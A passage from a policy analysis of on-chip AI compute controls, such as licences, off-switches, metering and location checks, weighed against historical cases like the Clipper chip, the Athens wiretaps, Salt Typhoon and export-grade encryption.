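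O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to establish this. The manufacturer could build a fixed group of chips that communicate quickly only with each other. Or each chip could carry a secure identity and connect with a limited number of others, and a regulator could raise or lower the limit. An adjustable limit goes well beyond reporting, because a regulator could lower it to break up a working cluster. The limit may also become less effective as developers get better at training over slow connections. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents, although it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the largest models.

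A report can include the type of work as well as the total. Software can try to tell AI training from other work by its pattern of power and network use. Ansari reports that one set of classifiers was 95 percent accurate across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested how well such classifiers perform when users try to disguise their work. Even with cooperative users, if the classifiers were wrong equally often on training and other work, a cloud company that ran 1,000 large scientific jobs would have about 50 wrongly flagged as AI training.

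The most detailed reports, which are much harder to produce, would prove that a developer had run a particular safety test or avoided a forbidden dataset, without showing the model to anyone. Ansari quotes an assessment that such proof is not yet possible without direct access to the customer's code or data, though the underlying technology is getting closer. The protected environment in Nvidia's H100 also covered work on only one chip, while a leading training run uses thousands. Nvidia has indicated that later generations will support larger groups of chips.

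Reports on a company's computing use would be valuable to rivals even if they contained no code, because the size and timing of a training run can reveal what the company is about to release. O'Gara and colleagues point out that leaks, or the fear of them, could intensify competition between developers. That would work against the mechanism's purpose of helping them slow down safely.

Other designs combine reporting with restriction. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip that would make verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. An accurate record is enough to support claims about the past, but claims about the future are credible only if something prevents the chip from breaking them, so the design must also be able to restrict the chip.

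### Chip licences and embedded off-switches

A chip licence is a short file that contains the chip's identity number, a licence number, the amount of work it permits, and the signature of whoever issued it. The chip stores the issuer's public key in memory that the owner can't change. When a licence arrives, the chip makes three checks:

1. It verifies the signature, so that nobody else can write licences.
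2. It compares the identity number with its own, so that one licence can't serve many chips.
3. It compares the licence number with that of the last licence it used, so that an old licence can't work twice.

If all three succeed, the chip unlocks the permitted amount of work, and a meter counts it down. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows until it receives another licence.

The chip makes these checks itself, so it needs no connection to the issuer while it works. *Resourced Authority* (2026) separates a slow process, in which an authority issues or renews licences online, from a fast local one, in which the chip enforces them. If the owner disconnects the chip, it still stops when its allowance runs out.

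Designs differ in what happens at expiry. In a scheme from the research institute RAND, which Ansari describes, the chip falls back to 1 percent of its normal performance. A 100-day training run would then take about 27 years. But a company with 100,000 chips would still have the equivalent of 1,000, enough to run some finished models for its customers, while a hospital with eight chips would have the equivalent of less than a tenth of one. The fallback therefore protects large owners much more than small ones.

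Licences could be introduced sooner than most other restrictions because they may not need new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a licensing design that manufacturers could deliver as an update to firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. It estimates that existing chips could support licences within a year if they have three fairly common security features. Intel On Demand, a commercial precedent, requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of Intel processors.

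*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a version that would be much harder to remove. It places thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip, each controlling a simple but essential piece of the chip's circuitry. A block generates a random number, the owner passes it to the licence issuer, and the issuer returns a licence valid only for that number. The block then adds to its allowance of operations, subtracts one for each operation, and halts its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero. To use the chip without permission, someone would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100.

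Petrie calls this a "deadman's switch" and explains that the issuer stops a chip by not sending new licences, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden and disconnected. Each block's allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a data centre recovering from a power cut would need new licences before it could resume work. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to restore communications after a failure, and emergency delivery by satellite or on physical storage devices.

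One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips, each with a thousand blocks that need two licences a day. The system would then have to issue 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. People could decide which customers were eligible, but software would have to sign the licences. Who controls that software and the list of eligible customers would matter at least as much as who formally holds the key.

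### Which mechanisms are backdoors or kill switches?

The table compares the mechanisms by what they reveal and what someone could do with the keys. It includes compulsory firmware updates because CNAS proposes a security module that would stop a chip from working unless its firmware was up to date.

| Mechanism | What leaves the chip | Can an outsider stop the chip? | Who holds the key | What a dishonest key-holder could do |
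|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A signed reply, and so a rough position | No, unless it has a region lock | The chip, after the manufacturer installs it | Vouch for false locations; the server operator could map data centres |
| Metering and attestation | Signed totals of work done and the state of the software | No | The chip, after the manufacturer installs it | Vouch for false reports; whoever receives the reports could leak them |
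| Chip licence or off-switch | An identity number or random number, perhaps with usage totals | Yes, by refusing to sign | The licence issuer | Halt a customer's chips, or secretly license a favoured user |
| Compulsory firmware update | The software version | Yes | The manufacturer, or a government that can direct it | Change how the chip works, and perhaps expose customers' data |

A chip licence or region lock is a kill switch, because it lets someone other than the owner stop the chip from working. Supporters sometimes describe licences in similar terms. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls them a "controllable pause button" that works after the hardware is already in use. People can reasonably disagree about whether governments should have such a button, but they should first acknowledge that a licence gives them one.

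Metering and location checks without a region lock send information out, but they are not kill switches. Neither they nor licences are backdoors, because none of them lets anyone into the system. CNAS states that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring nor "back doors", which is fair for these mechanisms if they are built as described. O'Gara and colleagues still expect suspicion, partly because of the Clipper chip, a device the US government promoted in the 1990s that gave its agencies a built-in way to listen to calls.

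Compulsory firmware updates come closest to being a backdoor. Signed updates are a normal security feature and usually protect a chip's owner by repairing weaknesses. But if the owner cannot refuse them, whoever controls the manufacturer's signing key can replace the software that enforces every other promise made about the chip. A location check that can't stop a chip today might be able to after an update, as the design for delivering licences through firmware shows. Depending on who can compel an update, critics may therefore be right that such a chip has a kill switch, although the location check itself is not one.

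Protection against tampering can also disable chips by accident. Some designs erase a chip's keys or destroy parts of its circuitry when sensors detect interference. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms would matter in a large cluster. If each chip averaged one false alarm every 100 years (an invented figure), a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day.

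### The off switch in electricity meters

Electricity companies have already faced many of these questions. In 2010 Britain was planning to replace 47 million gas and electricity meters with smart ones. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, in *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), pointed out that these would have a remote off switch, mainly so that companies could switch non-paying customers to prepayment without home visits or court orders. Anyone who gained control of the system could cut off millions of homes. In a companion paper, *On the security economics of electricity metering*, they contrasted the utility's wish to be able to disable any meter with the interests of a prudent state.

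They also saw how the switch might be put to new uses. The government planned to route communications with the meters through a central hub, which in principle would let it black out families who missed an energy-saving target. They saw no immediate threat of this but expected the possibility to make people uneasy. They wrote before most of the meters existed, so the paper is not evidence that anyone abused the switch.

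Some of their remedies would also suit chips. They proposed a notice period of perhaps 14 days before a customer moved to prepayment, so that a malicious order would become obvious before it took effect. They also suggested a reserve of about 20 kilowatt-hours that customers could release themselves. A chip licence could have a similar reserve, such as 30 days of normal operation after a refusal, to leave time for a court appeal. But a developer doing something dangerous would get the same 30 days.

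Another remedy was to make the switch unnecessary. During a shortage, the company could raise a customer's price from 15 pence to 150 pence per kilowatt-hour for two hours instead of cutting the supply, and households with batteries would switch to them. Chip regulators could similarly use location checks and usage reports to find violations, then rely on fines, lawsuits or orders to the data centre. That would work in a country with functioning courts but not against a government that was itself breaking an agreement, so an off-switch is most needed in the countries least likely to accept one.

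Daily limits on how many meters can change hands would be harder to apply to chips. Anderson and Fuloria suggested that a regulator's equipment might allow only a few thousand account takeovers a day, which would contain the damage from a stolen key. Such limits work when someone has to send a command, but a dishonest licence issuer could do harm by withholding renewals. Designers would have to limit refusals by making renewal automatic unless someone had followed a public procedure.

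### Multi-party authorisation and other protections

Petrie recommends multi-party authorisation to protect against theft of the licensing key. It protects much less well against refusal to issue legitimate licences, because requiring several parties to approve a licence also makes it easy to block.

Suppose five bodies share a key, and each has a 10 percent chance (an invented figure) of being unable or unwilling to sign a legitimate licence. If all five must sign, legitimate licences fail 41 percent of the time. If any three are enough, they fail about 0.9 percent of the time. Now suppose each body has a 10 percent chance of being willing to sign a licence that it shouldn't. The chance that somebody can license a forbidden project is 41 percent if one signature is enough, and about 0.9 percent if three are required. People who fear dangerous AI will therefore want to require more signatures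 than people who fear a kill switch. Requiring three out of five looks like a good compromise, but only if the bodies are independent. If one government can instruct all five, the scheme is no safer than a single key-holder.

One option is for software to renew every licence automatically unless, say, four out of five bodies agree to refuse. This protects owners from one hostile body but leaves open who runs the renewal software. Ansari lists other open questions, including who would choose the signatories and what should happen if one of them doesn't respond. He rates multi-party control of training runs as speculative, the lowest of his four levels of readiness.

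Shared control can also entrench its members. Anderson and Fuloria considered letting any three energy companies admit a new one by signing its key, but noted that the existing companies would have no commercial reason to sign. Governments that jointly controlled chip licences might be just as reluctant to admit another.

Backup keys involve a similar compromise. If every copy of a licensing key were destroyed, the chips that need it would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup could also be stolen. For electricity meters, Anderson and Fuloria suggested keeping the backup in a bank vault and releasing it only if the regulator applied to a court. They also asked whether regulators would be as keen to control everything if they were liable for failures. An issuer of chip licences that had to compensate owners for wrongful shutdowns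 would have a strong reason to be careful.

Designers can limit the data that a mechanism collects. O'Gara and colleagues would exempt gaming chips and other hardware that developers don't use for large-scale training. A location check could report only whether a chip is outside a prohibited area. Ansari thinks that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension, and a yes-or-no answer does give an investigator less information when something looks wrong. But it also makes a leak much less harmful, and an investigator with good reason for suspicion can seek a court order for more information.

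Open designs let outsiders look for mistakes and hidden functions. Anderson and Fuloria wanted the design and test plan for smart meters published, and complained that Britain had kept even the meter manufacturers' technical staff out of the meetings that settled the specification. Ansari reports recommendations that guarantee processors use open-source security components. A published design doesn't show that a particular chip follows it, so somebody also has to inspect the chips. Petrie proposes dismantling and photographing a sample.

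Random sampling is more likely to detect an unauthorised change when more chips contain it. If 1 percent of a batch had been altered, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95 percent of the time. If only ten chips in a batch of 100,000 had been altered, the chance would be about 3 percent. The inspectors would also have to recognise the change. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that no single technique gives enough protection and that manufacturers need several layers. This would be difficult for a country that imports all its advanced chips, since it would need either its own experts or someone else's that it trusts.

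Controls could also be kept off the AI chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme with separate, narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres, plus a jointly verified data centre that could run privacy-preserving computations. It estimates that countries could use this scheme to verify the regulation of data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Separate equipment should be easier to inspect, and a government that left the agreement could remove it without replacing its chips. But the equipment couldn't restrain chips whose owner had disconnected it.

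### What engineers have built and what exists only on paper

Several components of on-chip controls are already in commercial use. Nvidia's H100 has keys that the manufacturer installs in the hardware, firmware that the chip checks before starting, and counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. It can also attest to the software it is running. But engineers designed these features to protect cloud customers from each other and from outsiders. On-chip controls also have to withstand possible tampering by the chip's owner, who has years of physical access to it. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in hardware attestation.

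Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms, not all of them on the chip, into four levels of readiness. Those already deployable include cloud billing records, electricity monitoring, physical inspections and export controls, none of which needs a new function in the chip. Software-based location checks and attestation that builds on commercial features are near-term. On-chip metering, off-switches, remote disablement and guarantee processors still need research. The ratings are Ansari's judgements from a review of published work, not test results, and they take the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

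The rating for off-switches and the estimate that firmware could deliver chip licences within a year seem to conflict mostly because each author expects a different level of resistance. A licence in firmware might work on ordinary customers but fail against a well-funded opponent with a laboratory.

A licence scheme can be abused even if it isn't secure. A weak scheme would still stop the chips of a university or a hospital, which obey the law and have no means to evade the scheme, while the groups it was meant to stop found a way around it. A government could therefore be able to halt honest users years before it could halt dangerous ones. If it introduced weak licences as a first step, it would take on most of the risk of abuse for little of the safety benefit. Early location checks have less of this problem, because a flawed check gives wrong answers without stopping anyone's work.

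CNAS recommends introducing the mechanisms in stages. Early licences would cover exports to places with a high risk of smuggling. Designers would then make tampering leave permanent evidence that inspectors could find, and would work towards chips that resist tampering. Ansari thinks evidence of tampering is enough for international agreements, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals and records. A mechanism that only leaves evidence can't shut anything down, but it needs inspectors with access to the data centre, which some governments will find more intrusive than a function on a chip.

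### Who will hold the keys

Engineering studies mostly leave open who should control the mechanisms. Petrie treats the process for making authorisation decisions as out of scope but mentions domestic regulators or countries in an international agreement as possible decision-makers. O'Gara and colleagues call issuing licences primarily a policy question. This division of labour is sensible, but *Resourced Authority* calls the signing key "the locus of governance authority", and a chip's design cannot determine who will control that key in ten years.

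The chips themselves probably won't stay in use for long. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips currently stay in use for about three years, and Petrie assumes five. Someone who bought a chip with an off-switch in 2027 would probably have replaced it by 2032. The institution that holds the keys could last longer, together with a rule that each new generation of chips must include the mechanism. CNAS notes that governments need not use the features immediately after mandating them, so a later government could be the first to switch them on.

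A licence scheme would also be harder to end than a reporting scheme. If a legislature repealed a duty to report, companies could stop sending reports. But if it abolished the body that issued licences, every chip that still needed them would stop working. In Petrie's main design, the blocks need a new licence each time the chip powers on, so the issuer couldn't prevent this by issuing one permanent licence. It would have to keep signing licences until the last chip was retired, or publish its private key so that owners could sign their own. Publishing the key would be an unusually reliable way to end the scheme, because nobody could reverse it.

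Designers could also build an end date into the chip, so that the chip ran without a licence after, say, five years. The chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't change, and smugglers would eventually have working chips. But by then the chips would be two or three generations old, so the control would lose little of its value. A later government couldn't extend the control on chips already sold unless it could also force a firmware update.

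## Past cases of government access built into technology

In August 2025, shortly after Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that building a backdoor or a kill switch into a chip would help hackers, because a single flaw could endanger hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and other equipment that relies on its processors. Nvidia cited as proof the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, used the same example against the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act. The history of Clipper supports less of this argument than either organization claimed. Three cases that Nvidia did not mention support it better, although none of them involved a kill switch.

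### The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls, and US officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, then in AT&T's research division, tells the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, hurriedly designed a chip that encrypted calls but let investigators unlock them. AT&T agreed to use it in return for large government orders, and recalled its original model. The government announced the chip, called Clipper, in April 1993 and gave other manufacturers an incentive to use it too. Firms needed a special licence to export strong encryption, which US law treated as a munition, but they could export Clipper products freely.

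Clipper used a design called key escrow. Each chip had its own secret key, and two agencies each held half of a copy. With every call, the chip sent its serial number and the key to that call, which it had locked with its secret key. An investigator with a warrant would record the call, read the serial number and ask both agencies for their halves, which together unlocked the call. Neither agency could do this alone, so Clipper was an early example of multi-party authorisation.

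In 1994 Blaze tested sample devices from the NSA. He found that users could keep the strong encryption while making the access message useless to investigators, because the receiving chip's check on it was too weak to detect a fake. The New York Times put the story on its front page.

The flaw in Clipper weakened the government's access and left users' privacy intact. Nvidia wrote vaguely of flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software, and the Center wrongly wrote that the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian computer standards for the US government, explained the flaw's actual effect on 2 June 1994 in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It quoted Blaze's draft, in which he wrote that none of his methods let an attacker read encrypted traffic. It added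 that his techniques were too slow for most phone calls, and that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would probably just use a different device. NIST meant this last point as a defence of Clipper, but it is also one of the best objections to it.

Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without his paper. Software could increasingly encrypt messages at almost no cost, whereas Clipper needed special hardware, and AT&T's devices sold for over $1,000 each. The agencies' database of keys would also have been a very attractive target for thieves. Only AT&T made a full product with the chip. By 1996 the original plan had collapsed. Officials tried to revive it as "key recovery", then gave up at the end of the decade and relaxed the export rules.

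Too few people used Clipper to show whether thieves would have stolen the keys or officials would have abused them, but its history does show that buyers avoid a product with government access when they have a cheap alternative. Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives, since nobody can replace an H100 with free software. That may change as Chinese chips improve, and the Center expects some countries to turn to Chinese suppliers if American chips carry tracking functions.

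Clipper also supports the case for publishing designs. The NSA kept the encryption method and the details of the access message secret, but an outsider with devices to test found the weakness within about a year of the announcement. A chip licence would rely on a digital signature, which is much harder to fake than Clipper's access message, but other parts of a secret design could contain mistakes just as basic.

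### Vodafone Greece, 2004 to 2005

The clearest known abuse of a built-in access function took place in Athens. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs it from parliamentary testimony and company records. Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile network, ran its calls through switches made by the Swedish company Ericsson, whose software could copy a customer's calls to the police when a court ordered a wiretap.

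Vodafone had not bought this function, but a routine upgrade in early 2003 installed part of it anyway. The new software could copy calls. It did not include the separate program that staff use to enter wiretap requests and auditors use to compare those requests with the taps actually running. Vodafone's switches could therefore tap phones, but the company lacked the usual tool for detecting the taps.

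In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, someone installed hidden software on three of Vodafone Greece's telephone switches. The software used Ericsson's built-in wiretapping function to send copies of calls to other mobile phones. The intruders targeted about 100 people, including the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Nobody noticed until January 2005, when an update to the hidden software stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson traced the fault and warned Vodafone on 4 March.

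Vodafone's response made the intruders harder to catch. It removed the software within days, which almost certainly alerted them, and it later wiped access logs and destroyed visitor records. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million in December 2006. Investigators still had not identified the intruders when Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in July 2007.

Blaze and Steven Bellovin, another computer security researcher, both concluded that interception functions attract abuse, as Spinellis noted at the time. In *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), Bellovin put equal weight on record-keeping, and the missing audit program suggests that careless installation was part of the problem. But the intruders' software hid its list of tapped numbers outside the official record, so an audit that compared the two official lists might have missed it.

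The intruders took control of an existing function without stealing a master key. The function was in software that engineers could change without switching off the network. Nvidia considers software tools acceptable and hardware controls dangerous, but the Athens function was software. Vodafone's lack of control over it mattered more than that distinction. For AI chips, the case is most directly relevant to dormant functions and compulsory firmware updates. Like the Greek switches, a chip with a dormant licensing function would contain something that its owner did not ask for and had no tools to monitor.

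### American wiretap law and Salt Typhoon

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The law worked as Congress intended for decades. Then in 2024, US officials disclosed Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign they attribute to the Chinese government. Jacobs reports in *FCC rolls back plan to make cybersecurity a legal duty* that the hackers had penetrated more than 200 American phone and internet providers over several years.

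In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said the intruders had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered requests from law enforcement. A foreign intelligence service could use the information about those requests to learn which of its agents American investigators were watching.

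The evidence that built-in access enabled the Salt Typhoon intrusions is weaker than in the Athens case, though critics of such access often treat Salt Typhoon as the same problem on a larger scale. The two agencies did not attribute the compromised communications to the wiretap systems. In December 2024, officials told reporters that the intruders seemed to want broad access to Americans' information, according to Fortune (2024). Federal News Network's *FCC to vote on reversing cyber rules adopted after Salt Typhoon hack* (2025) quotes a later CISA advisory that described attacks on the large routers that carry internet traffic. The intruders would probably have broken in and taken call records even if Congress had never passed CALEA. But the law ensured that carriers across the country had wiretap systems and records of their use, which a general break-in could also reach.

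The aftermath may be more relevant to AI controls than the intrusion. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, ruled that CALEA also obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. Late that year, under a new chairman, it voted two to one to revoke the ruling in favor of voluntary cooperation. The majority argued that Congress had never intended CALEA to be a general cybersecurity law, and that detailed rules would keep carriers following checklists while attackers changed their methods.

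It is hard to tell whether voluntary cooperation is working. In February 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell complained that AT&T and Verizon had refused to hand over independent reviews of their security and had blocked the reviewer from releasing them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026). That September, senators from both parties proposed voluntary industry standards with independent certification, according to DiMolfetta's *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (2026). A federal agency's report had warned of telecom weaknesses years before the Salt Typhoon intrusions, but the government withheld it, according to iTnews' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*.

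More than thirty years after Congress ordered carriers to build wiretap access, American officials still disagree about whether the same law requires carriers to secure the surrounding network. Legislators could easily leave the same gap with chips by specifying exactly what a location check must report while letting each manufacturer decide how well to protect the server that collects the answers. The FCC majority's worry about rigid checklists is reasonable, but legislators could address it by making companies liable for breaches and letting them choose their defences.

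### Export-grade encryption and the flaws of 2015

The export rules that were supposed to make Clipper attractive also weakened web encryption. In the mid-1990s, engineers designing the protocol that protects web traffic, now called TLS, complied with the rules by including a deliberately weak "export-grade" option, with keys of no more than 512 bits. Researchers first broke an encryption key of that size in 1999. The US government relaxed its rules in 2000, and the next version of the protocol included an instruction for developers to stop using the weak option. Web browsers gradually dropped it.

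In 2015 many servers still supported weak encryption from the 1990s. That March, researchers published a flaw called FREAK, and two months later an overlapping group published a similar one called Logjam. Both flaws let someone who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website force the connection to use the old encryption, even when both ends supported something much stronger. The attacker could then read or alter whatever passed between them, including passwords.

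Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues report in *A Messy State of the Union* (2017) that, in internet-wide scans, more than 25 percent of all HTTPS servers (those offering encrypted web connections) still supported the weak option that FREAK exploited. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues scanned the million most popular web domains for *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) and found 539,000 HTTPS sites. Of these, 8.4 percent, or about 45,000, still supported the weak option that Logjam exploited.

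In the wider set of 14.3 million servers with certificates that browsers trust, Adrian and colleagues put the affected share at 3.4 percent in their introduction and 4.9 percent in their detailed results. The higher figure fits their other numbers better. They counted about 653,000 such servers using one of the two most common weak settings and say these made up 92.5 percent of the affected group. That implies about 706,000 affected servers, or 4.9 percent.

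The percentages for FREAK and Logjam are not directly comparable because one covers all HTTPS servers and the other covers popular sites. Among popular sites, 10 percent were vulnerable to FREAK and 8 percent to Logjam, according to Nadia Heninger's slides, *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*. The slides also list DROWN, a third flaw that stems from the same rules and affected 25 percent of popular sites when researchers published it in 2016.

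The most common weak setting in the Logjam scan came from Apache, a popular web server program. Apache's developers added it in 2005, five years after the government relaxed the rules that made it necessary. Adrian and colleagues say that libraries and servers kept such options so that old software could still connect. No law required this, and probably nobody thought of it as a policy decision.

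These papers measured exposure and did not find that criminals had used either flaw. Makers of browsers and other software released updates soon after the researchers told them. Even so, this is the best-documented case of a government control that did damage long after the rule behind it had lapsed. Export-grade encryption was intended only for foreign customers, but by 2015 it had also weakened the connections of Americans using modern browsers. In *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian (2016) blames the regulations for weakening the protocol's design.

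The Center makes a similar argument about chips. The same chip models go to American hospitals, military systems and allied governments, so an adversary who found a flaw in the location function could use it to locate sensitive equipment in those places. It adds that old chips would keep their flaws after the rules changed. AI chips have short working lives, which limits this problem, but manufacturers reuse code from one generation to the next, much as Apache kept its weak setting through years of new versions. A legislature that repeals a chip control should therefore require manufacturers to remove it from new designs by a set date.

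### What carries over to on-chip controls

The table sets each case beside the proposal it most resembles.

| Case | Power that the feature created | Known misuse | Closest on-chip counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | To unlock encrypted calls using two stored half-keys | None, though users could evade it | The central key store of a chip licence scheme |
| Vodafone Greece | To copy calls inside the network | Unknown intruders tapped about 100 phones | Dormant functions and compulsory firmware updates |
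| CALEA | To copy calls, with records of who was under investigation | Intruders copied some of those records | The stored results of location checks and usage reports |
| Export-grade encryption | To break a deliberately weak option | None known | An outdated function that manufacturers never removed |

A location check has little in common with Clipper, because nobody can use the chip's signing key to decrypt the owner's data. The closest parallel is the CALEA case, since an intruder might copy the information the system had collected, such as a map of a country's data centres.

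Chip licences don't hold decryption keys either, but they would let someone stop the owner's equipment remotely, which none of the four cases involved. In some ways a theft would do less damage than with Clipper. A spy who stole Clipper's keys could have decrypted years of recorded calls, and nobody could have made them secret again, whereas an issuer that wrongly refused a licence could still sign one later. But the harm would be immediate, and for a hospital or a power company a day without computing might be worse than a leak. Clipper was also voluntary, so customers who distrusted it could buy something else. A law requiring licences in all advanced chips would remove that choice.

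Nvidia is right to object to kill switches, but the Clipper chip is the wrong example. It is a good argument against giving governments stored keys to private communications, which none of the main on-chip proposals would do. Nvidia's list of endangered equipment is also broader than most of those proposals, since it includes game consoles. The Center is also wrong to say that the Chip Security Act would in effect install a kill switch. The 2025 version required location verification and directed government departments to study whether chips should have further functions, including ways to disable illegally acquired chips. A study can lead to a mandate, but Congress would have to make another decision first.

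Nvidia also distinguished hardwired controls from software that customers choose to use. That distinction has become less clear since the company decided to require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software.

In all four cases, the proven or possible harm came mainly from outsiders. The available evidence does not show that any government that ordered the access used it for an improper purpose. Many opponents of lasting AI controls fear this kind of abuse most, and these cases neither confirm it nor rule it out. They are much better evidence that outsiders can exploit an access function, and that the authorities may not find out for months or years.

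### Remote locks on stolen phones

People who favour remote control of chips sometimes point to phones, which owners can lock after a theft. Nvidia rejects the comparison because the phone's owner chooses and controls the feature. The difference is important, but phones are the largest test of remote disabling so far.

In 2013, Apple introduced Activation Lock, which makes a stolen iPhone unusable without the owner's password. California has required a similar feature on new smartphones since July 2015. Officials in San Francisco, New York and London reported large falls in iPhone theft in the year after Apple's change. The lock may not have caused all of the decline, and phone theft in London later became serious again, partly because thieves can sell locked phones for parts or ship them abroad. In 2014, criminals used stolen passwords to lock some Australian owners' phones and demanded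 payment. But there is no well-known case of an attacker locking millions of phones, although the system has run for more than a decade and depends on Apple's servers.

Remote locks on personal devices have a good record, showing that they do not always end in disaster. One reason is that each lock responds to one owner's account, so a thief who steals a password can usually affect only that person's devices. A chip licence issuer, by contrast, could stop every customer's chips at once.

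Chip makers could copy the safer arrangement by letting only the registered owner disable a stolen chip. That would help a data centre after a burglary, but it would not stop registered owners from reselling their chips to smugglers, or developers from breaking safety rules with chips they lawfully own. The version of remote locking with a good record therefore does not address the problem that most advocates of chip licences have in mind.

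### Successes and failures that nobody recorded

The Athens wiretaps led to five investigations, and FREAK and Logjam led to academic papers and news coverage, but wiretap systems that work as intended get little attention. According to Blaze, American authorities reported 3,194 legal wiretaps in 2010. At that rate there would have been about 96,000 in the first thirty years of CALEA, and hardly any of them appear in debates about backdoors.

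The official count is also incomplete because it includes only authorised wiretaps. Some failures leave no record. The Athens intruders went unnoticed for five months and were discovered only because they broke the text-message service. More careful intruders elsewhere might never have been caught. Historical cases therefore omit an unknown number of both failures and successes, and there is no good way to tell which number is larger.

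Four failures could come from five access systems or five hundred, so estimating how often such systems go wrong would require a list of all of them, including the uneventful ones, and a way to detect hidden abuse. Without that list, the cases can show how a control might fail and how bad the results can be, but not how likely abuse is, which a decision about installing controls early depends on. That likelihood should also differ by design, since a phone lock and a master licensing key have little in common beyond the ability to switch something off.

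Governments could collect better evidence on chip controls than they did on earlier forms of access. The United States has published annual wiretap statistics since the Nixon administration, and in 2002 it began to count the cases in which encryption had blocked investigators. Blaze used that count to test a longstanding police claim that strong encryption would leave them unable to investigate. In 2010 investigators encountered encryption in six wiretaps, and it did not keep evidence from them in any of the six. A law on chip controls could similarly require the operator to publish every refusal, emergency use and known breach, and to have an outside auditor check the figures.

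## Past cases of registries and reporting put to other uses

In the telecommunications cases, the known harm came mainly from outsiders. With official records, the government that collected the information, or the one that replaced it, has often put it to new uses itself. This has happened with bank reports, tax files and census returns, all of which resemble an AI registry more closely than a telephone switch does.

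### What AI registries would hold

Much of the information already exists. Ansari notes that cloud companies record which chips each customer uses, the hours of use, and the power and bandwidth consumed, for billing and fraud detection. A know-your-customer rule would add the customer's ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose. A chip registry would list owners and locations, and developers would report their large training runs and serious safety incidents. The table shows what three kinds of reader could learn from each record.

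| Record | Police agency | Rival firm | Foreign spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owners and locations | Which building to search and whose equipment to seize | How much capacity a competitor has bought, and when | Which data centres to sabotage or infiltrate |
| Large training runs | Whether a developer has crossed a legal threshold | When a competitor's next model is likely to appear | How far ahead a country's best developer is |
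| Cloud customers | Who rents AI chips, who pays and when the work began | Which customers to approach | Which companies do sensitive work for the government |
| Safety incidents | Grounds for investigating the developer | Weaknesses in a competitor's product | A flaw that the developer hasn't yet fixed |

Even a small customer's records can be revealing. If a newspaper rented 64 chips to search a large leak of government documents, its cloud account would show when the work started and which employee opened the account. Police looking for the source would want those records. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use badly designed chip mechanisms to increase surveillance and perhaps suppress legitimate activity.

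Ansari describes a more cautious design by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in which the cloud company only counts each customer's chip-hours, never looking at their data or code, and sets warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold. But a customer can avoid the warnings by splitting the work among several companies. To detect this, the companies or a regulator would have to pool their records, which would tempt spies and prying officials.

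### Bank reports

American banks have reported on their customers under the Bank Secrecy Act since the 1970s. They must file a currency transaction report when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and a suspicious-activity report when a transaction might indicate a crime. They may not tell the customer about a suspicious-activity report. Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and 21.5 million currency transaction reports, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that stores the reports.

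Investigators don't need a warrant to search the reports that banks must file by law. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Miller* that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in records held by their bank. Congress added some protection two years later but exempted these reports. In fiscal 2025, 464 federal, state and local agencies could search FinCEN's database of the reports, and officials ran more than 63.9 million searches. Over 25,000 people had access in 2023, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024).

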